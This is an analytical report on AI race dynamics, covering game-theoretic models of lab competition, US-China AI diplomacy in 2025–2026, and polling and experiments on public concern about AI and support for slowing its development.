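| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, doom nine times as bad as winning is good | 10% | No such level short of certain doom |

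In all these versions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and an assurance game when it is higher. The claim that AI is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how likely disaster is and how bad it would be compared with losing.

### Why a lab that fears disaster might still rush

The LessWrong essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, yet they run companies that build AI. One explanation is that each company trusts itself more than its rivals. In the two-lab example, if B rushes, A should rush too whenever A's own risk is below 1/12, regardless of B's risk.

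Suppose each lab thinks that its own haste carries a 3 percent risk of disaster and its rival's 30 percent. Each then expects a 32 percent chance of disaster if both rush, and each still does better by rushing, though both would much prefer that neither did. Grace's argument fails here because the labs take the danger seriously but think it comes mostly from each other. They can't both be right about who is more dangerous, so an independent assessment of their safety might do more good than another warning about extinction.

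Even sincere people will differ in their estimates of the danger. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Schmachtenberger's slower version of the trap works similarly, because those who see little danger get ahead and gain influence.

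A lab may also value winning more than the example assumes. If rushing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, it would be the better choice against a careful rival at any risk below about 19 percent. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing could see speed as a matter of personal survival. But an article in Lawfare points out that competition in AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy new knowledge. If a lead doesn't last, a lab should not take enormous risks to get it.

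Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to build a lead and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. China might attack before the United States won, and an American government that won might not care about safety. The United States would also have to become cautious just when stopping is hardest, after taking great risks to get ahead.

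The last explanation is that most of the loss falls on other people. If a disaster destroyed a company but its leaders lost only their jobs and shares, they might count it as −2, and rushing would always be the better choice for them at any risk below 17 percent. Liability would make them bear more of the loss, but it couldn't do so after human extinction, because no court could collect damages. This explanation also fits everyday dangers, such as chatbots that harm children, better than a model in which everyone dies.

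### What happens when labs can choose how careful to be

Labs can cut some safety work without abandoning all of it. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 journal article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI.

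A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so the most it can expect from winning is *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*, and the leader can choose a safety level up to that limit, with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls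 to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman mainly found that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know might be far enough ahead not to need to.

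This supports Harris's claim that competition itself can produce danger, and gives him reason to be careful about transparency. Labs help each other by sharing safety methods, but they may speed each other up by revealing exactly how close they are to a breakthrough. The model leaves out agreements and assumes that the first AI decides everything, so it shows what an unregulated race could do but doesn't prove that labs must act this way.

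### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race, such as neglected safety and conflict between countries, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. It suggested that researchers look for descriptions that encourage cooperation instead. The paper was written more than five years before Harris and Raskin gave their talk.

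Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing towards superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though he does not deny that companies compete. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case and says that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Harris and Raskin described that race between companies, so this criticism applies mostly to how politicians and executives adapted the idea.

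Transformer, drawing on research by its reporter, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes who benefited from talk of an AI race. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise finds that arms-race language has encouraged American politicians to give up regulation.

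The evidence about China is mixed. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, and the state has not gathered its computing power into one project. But the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and President Xi Jinping told senior officials in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and that the country must master advanced chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing debates policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public statements. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) thought that no race to AGI was yet under way, despite the talk of one. This suggests that the strongest claims about China went beyond the evidence, not that the rivalry was invented.

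Even an invented race can become real if countries are in an assurance game. In Grace's game with a 50 percent risk, a country is better off building if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to build. A speech or an intelligence report that raised this estimate from 10 to 30 percent would be enough to start the race. In the two-lab example with an 8 percent risk, a lab should rush only if it thinks its rival is more than about 77 percent likely to rush, so a rumour would be less likely to change its choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, beliefs about the other side make no difference, because rushing is better whatever the other side does.

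At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening of the new American AI plan, which declared a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. This one remark does not show that Chinese policy changed, but it shows how one country's declaration of a race could weaken support for safeguards in another.

Harris and Boeree ran a similar risk when they told audiences that no company could stop alone. In an assurance game, people also need to hear that their rivals might be willing to stop. Both speakers discussed past agreements, though, which makes their account less dangerous than simply announcing a race. Grace's objection still applies to anyone who assumes the other players are certain to race and so stops trying to persuade them.

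### What companies and governments did in 2026

A lab that believed caution was always in its interest would slow down alone. A lab in an assurance game would slow down once it trusted its rivals to do the same. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma might welcome a joint agreement but would break it unless there was a penalty for doing so. The events of autumn 2026 fit the last two descriptions better than the first.

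That September, leaders of several large AI companies publicly supported slowing development. Some employees, including Hubinger and Coxon at Anthropic, had gone further. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

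The companies still kept building more powerful models. They evidently did not think slowing down alone was in their interest, either because they thought the risk from their own work was low or because they feared losing to someone else. Amodei's request shows he wanted to coordinate, but it does not show whether he thought talking would be enough. An exemption for talks would be enough only in an assurance game, because it provides no inspections or penalties.

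On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In their account, the labs are like the petrol stations, whose customers gain when the owners fail to cooperate. This fits Andreessen's view of the race well. The lawsuit does not show that the companies agreed to anything, but it makes talking about a slowdown riskier for their leaders, and so slightly more credible as a sign of what they want.

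Antitrust law also makes it harder to solve an assurance game by talking. Competitors need to learn whether the others will slow down, but discussing this can lead to legal action against them. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce that November, most of the competition experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required all companies to meet the same safety standard would avoid much of the problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a private deal.

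The US government showed little interest in leading a slowdown. Trump played down calls for one, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as announcing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration had allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to explain if American officials believed losing the race would be fatal. They may have wanted the sales, or hoped to keep China dependent on American technology.

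Contacts between the two countries also increased. In the spring, Transformer noted a report that they were considering official talks on AI. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks.

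One would expect these talks in an assurance game, where each side wants to know whether the other would accept restraint. They would achieve much less in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither country has accepted inspections or a penalty for going ahead. But even committed rivals can want to prevent accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for more than two decades. An agreement to limit the training of the most powerful models, with inspectors in both countries' data centres, would be much better evidence that the two governments wanted to leave the race.

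## Whether public understanding of the AI race changed

People can worry about AI without wanting it slowed down, and they can want a slowdown without knowing why companies keep going, but polls often conflate the three. Harris, Raskin and Boeree cared about all of them, but used the race framing mainly to explain the companies' behaviour. Pollsters have measured worry many times since 2021 but have hardly ever asked people why AI companies don't slow down.

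### Worry rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off

The Pew Research Center's surveys are the most useful series because Pew repeats the same question. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) gives the first three sets of answers.

| Pew survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
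|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July to 6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |

Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel from randomly chosen home addresses, according to its *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Samples this large have a sampling error of only one or two points, so the 14-point rise in concern between the last two surveys was too large to be sampling error. The share of people with mixed feelings fell by 10 points and the share of enthusiasts by 5, which suggests that much of the new concern came from people who had been ambivalent.

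The rise did not continue. In 2026, 52 percent were again more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned (TechSpot, 2026). Harris and others campaigned throughout those three years, and AI became far more capable, but this measure was back at its August 2023 level.

Trends differ slightly on other survey questions. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Gallup (2026) reported that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years dipped from 75 to 73 percent in 2025, then rose to 79 percent.

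In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61 percent of the 4,415 adults who answered online believed that AI could threaten civilization (De Gent, 2023, *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds*). 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* adds that about 70 percent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters agreed, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's. The poll was taken only once, so it can't show whether the talk or anything else had changed people's minds.

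Answers about extinction also depend heavily on how the pollster asks. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023), an overview of about 28 polls from that year, cites two surveys in which the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 1 percent and 15 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of people named AI as the most important political issue. Respondents who agree that AI threatens humanity may therefore think little about it outside the survey.

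### Why the polls cannot credit any one event

Pew asked its question in December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out, and did not publish results from asking it again until August 2023. Almost all the events that might have raised concern happened between those dates.

| Date | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 12–18 December | Pew survey: 38% more concerned than excited |
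| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft introduces its Bing chatbot |
| 9 March | Harris and Raskin give the "AI Dilemma" talk in San Francisco |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter; Harris and Raskin appear on NBC |
| 24 March | The Center releases the talk as a podcast; the New York Times runs the essay with Harari |
| 5 April | The talk goes onto YouTube |
| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI |
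| 9–15 May | Reuters/Ipsos poll: 61% see a threat to civilization |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies in the Senate |
| 30 May | Heads of AI labs and leading researchers sign a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 18–21 July | First AI Policy Institute poll with YouGov |
| 31 July to 6 August | Pew survey: 52% more concerned than excited |

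Two polls eight months apart can show the combined effect of these events but not how much each contributed. Monthly polls would have helped only a little, because several events happened within days of one another and some helped cause others. For example, NBC would have had less reason to interview Harris and Raskin if millions of people had not just tried ChatGPT, and the pause letter used GPT-4 as its limit. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, so people who had used a chatbot at work and disliked it could have changed the result.

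The recording of the talk could by itself explain only a small part of the rise in Pew's series. It has had about 3.6 million views. Even if each had come from a different American adult, that would be about 1.4 percent of the country's roughly 260 million adults, a tenth of the rise. The talk may have reached many more people through journalists and politicians who saw it, but no poll asked respondents where they had got their ideas about AI.

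### How many people want AI slowed down

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution, began polling that summer. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for it, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* (2023). The main result, announced in AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, was that 72 percent wanted to slow down the development and use of AI.

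Other pollsters got much lower figures in the same year. In a Public First poll cited in AI Impacts' overview, 33 percent of people wanted AI development slowed, 39 percent wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11 percent wanted it to go faster. The institute had made people choose between slower and faster. Much of the gap seems to come from the middle option, since 75 percent of the Public First respondents who wanted a change chose slower. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that when people were asked what they thought of the pace of AI development, rather than what should be done about it, 49 percent thought it too fast, 30 percent thought it fine and 2.5 percent thought it too slow.

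Support for a slowdown also drops when pollsters describe it as a legal requirement. The AI Policy Institute found 49 percent in favour of a legally enforced pause on advanced research and 25 percent against. These answers are unstable. Support for the six-month pause was 58, 56 and 80 percent in three YouGov polls.

More recent polls suggest that more people now want AI to develop more slowly. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 2 percent said it was too slow. That September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent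 of Republicans.

Both figures are about 15 points above the 2023 AIMS result. The organizations used different samples and wording, so the true increase could be smaller. AI was also moving faster by 2026, so someone whose idea of a sensible pace had not changed could have answered "about right" in 2023 and "too fast" in 2026. By September 2026 people had also heard company leaders themselves call for a slowdown, as *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted in reporting the poll.

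### What people think about the race with China

When pollsters mention a race, they nearly always mean one between countries. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 85 percent of adults agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have better AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). That spring, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 37 percent chose 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presented this as a "resounding yes" to the White House's view that the country must win.

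That reading is too simple, because the same public chooses caution in most polls that make it weigh the two.

| Poll | Cautious choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for, 9% for speed |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should go slowly and get AI right, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% for, 23% for speed |
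| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down to reduce the danger, even if the country might fall behind | Split |

Change Research, a polling company, put its question to 2,702 registered voters. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, also cites the company's March 2025 poll, in which most voters wanted to protect America's lead but most preferred strict rules if they had to choose. Axios, in *Americans to business* (2025), concluded from its own poll that people had resisted the industry's story of a "do-or-die AI race". The Politico poll is a reason not to overstate these findings. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reported that its respondents were divided over whether to risk falling behind, even though 63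 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

A poll's sponsor can bring out whichever side of this mixed opinion suits it by choosing what to ask. In a November 2025 poll of 1,978 voters by TechNet, a technology industry group, 69 percent said they would be concerned if adversaries such as China won the race. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) does not list among its key findings a question about what voters would give up to prevent that. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI, according to Time.

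Americans are also less enthusiastic about winning the AI race than politicians' speeches suggest. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43 percent thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Only 26 percent of those under 30 agreed. Over a third of all respondents thought China was already ahead, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

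None of this shows that people understand the trap. A voter may accept falling behind China because the race seems unimportant, which is nearly the opposite of seeing how it drives everyone's behaviour. Support for rules that also bind rivals would be stronger evidence, and *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found some. Its respondents rated American dominance as very important but still preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships for governing AI. However, people can favour international bodies for many reasons other than understanding the trap.

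### What people think drives the companies

In May 2026, CBS News/YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. This is the closest a large representative poll has come to asking about the companies' reasons. Seventy-eight percent said yes to replacing human workers, 78 percent to giving the companies more power, 71 percent to scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent to making tasks easier (CBS News, 2026).

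The answers fit Senator Murphy's explanation, that companies want profit and power, better than Harris's, but respondents could not choose Harris's because keeping up with competitors was not on the list of purposes. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) called power and replacing workers "top motives", although respondents had only answered yes or no to each purpose, without ranking them.

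California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* did ask about competition between AI companies, and 91 percent of respondents agreed that it makes the companies less likely to slow down for safety. But the respondents were readers of a news site who had chosen to take part, not a representative sample of the public. They also agreed with nearly everything else in the survey. For example, 95 percent said AI could distort information on a large scale, and 90 percent said profit-driven companies could not be trusted to put truth and safety first. Someone who simply distrusts AI companies would agree with all three statements.

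Gallup's question about who should write the rules for AI gives slight, indirect evidence about whether the public understood the race. Only 16 percent thought each company should be allowed to make its own rules, while 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set and 54 percent wanted the government to set them. People who understood the competitive trap would want shared rules, but so would people who had never thought about competition and merely disliked companies policing themselves.

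### Experiments on race messages

A survey experiment avoids the problem of simultaneous causes. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the text. The only sizable experiment to test messages about an AI arms race predates the talk by almost five years. In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who described the results in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in January 2019.

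Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
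- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All of them then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so most people did not treat racing and cooperating as opposites.

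Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, though GovAI does not explain what the percentage refers to, and it did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war and changed little, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the warning itself. Testing three articles on two statements also meant making six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 percent test (1 − 0.95⁶).

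The experiment compared messages about a race, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the idea itself, because even the group that received no article had read that a race was beginning. It was also about governments and weapons, so a person who learned from it that arms races are dangerous would still not know why OpenAI released a chatbot early.

A Gallup poll in the spring of 2025 suggests that mentioning a rival can push opinion the other way. Of 3,128 adults, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support roughly doubled to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions, and seeing the contrast may have exaggerated the change. But one would expect this result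 in an assurance game, and it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race could start one.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race rather than asking their opinions about one. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so attitude to risk alone could not explain it. This supports the claim that competition can make ordinary people reckless. The experiment doesn't show whether hearing that claim changes anyone's view of AI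 companies, because it varied the risk and kept the competition the same.

Two other recent studies are closely related but do not settle the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulations with different features, but did not vary how it described AI development. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment, showed about half of 42 members of a LessWrong chat group an imagined crisis over a Chinese breakthrough, then asked all of them how likely the United States and China were to cooperate. With so few participants, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments on AI headlines did not include competition.

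An experiment to test the framing itself would need four groups. One would watch the part of the "AI Dilemma" talk that explains the race, and another would watch an equally long part about dangers such as fake voices. A third would see a message about beating China, and the fourth would watch something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of explaining the race from the effect of alarming viewers.

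Everyone would then answer an open question about what would happen if one leading AI company stopped work on a dangerous model. A good answer would be that the others would carry on and the careful company would fall behind. But someone who thinks all executives are greedy might answer the same way, so the survey should also ask whether those executives would accept a law that stopped everyone at once. Harris's explanation suggests that some would accept it, while Murphy's suggests that they would fight it. The survey should also measure support for regulation, for a slowdown and for racing ahead, then repeat the questions a month later. Each group would need about 1,560 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 55 percent.

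Such an experiment could show that people can learn about the trap from the framing, but not that they did so in 2023. Showing that would require answers to the same question from before the talk.

### How often the news called AI a race

There appears to be no published count comparing how often news coverage described AI as a race before and after March 2023. Scattered examples show that the word was in use long before then. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the technology industry, recalled that its 2019 report had noted talk of a US-China arms race "gaining currency in public discourse". It said this talk had since grown from an occasional remark into an established position in government and industry.

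Race language about companies also came from outside the talk. In a story on its May 2023 poll, carried by GDN Online, Reuters said that ChatGPT had "kicked off an AI arms race" between companies such as Microsoft and Google. Journalists could see the two companies announcing rival products and call that a race without relying on a theory.

By 2025 many of the loudest voices wanted the race to go faster. That January, according to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, addressed a newspaper advertisement to President Trump with the words "America Must Win the AI War". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and arguing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Counting uses of the phrase "AI race" would therefore not separate supporters of the race, such as Cruz, from critics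 such as Harris.

A useful study would collect stories about AI from a fixed set of newspapers, broadcasters and websites from 2022 through 2024. It would measure the share of those stories that mention a race, because the raw count would rise with AI coverage even if journalists described AI just as before. People reading a sample of the stories would record who was racing, whether the story treated the race as a danger or a contest to win, and whether it explained why one company could not stop alone.

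Even this would not separate the talk's influence from that of the pause letter, which reached the news in the same weeks. Researchers might be able to separate them by tracing distinctive phrases through later stories and checking whom the journalists quoted. "Out-of-control race" came from the letter, while "race to recklessness" and the three rules of technology came from Harris and Raskin. This method would miss anyone who took up the argument but put it in their own words.
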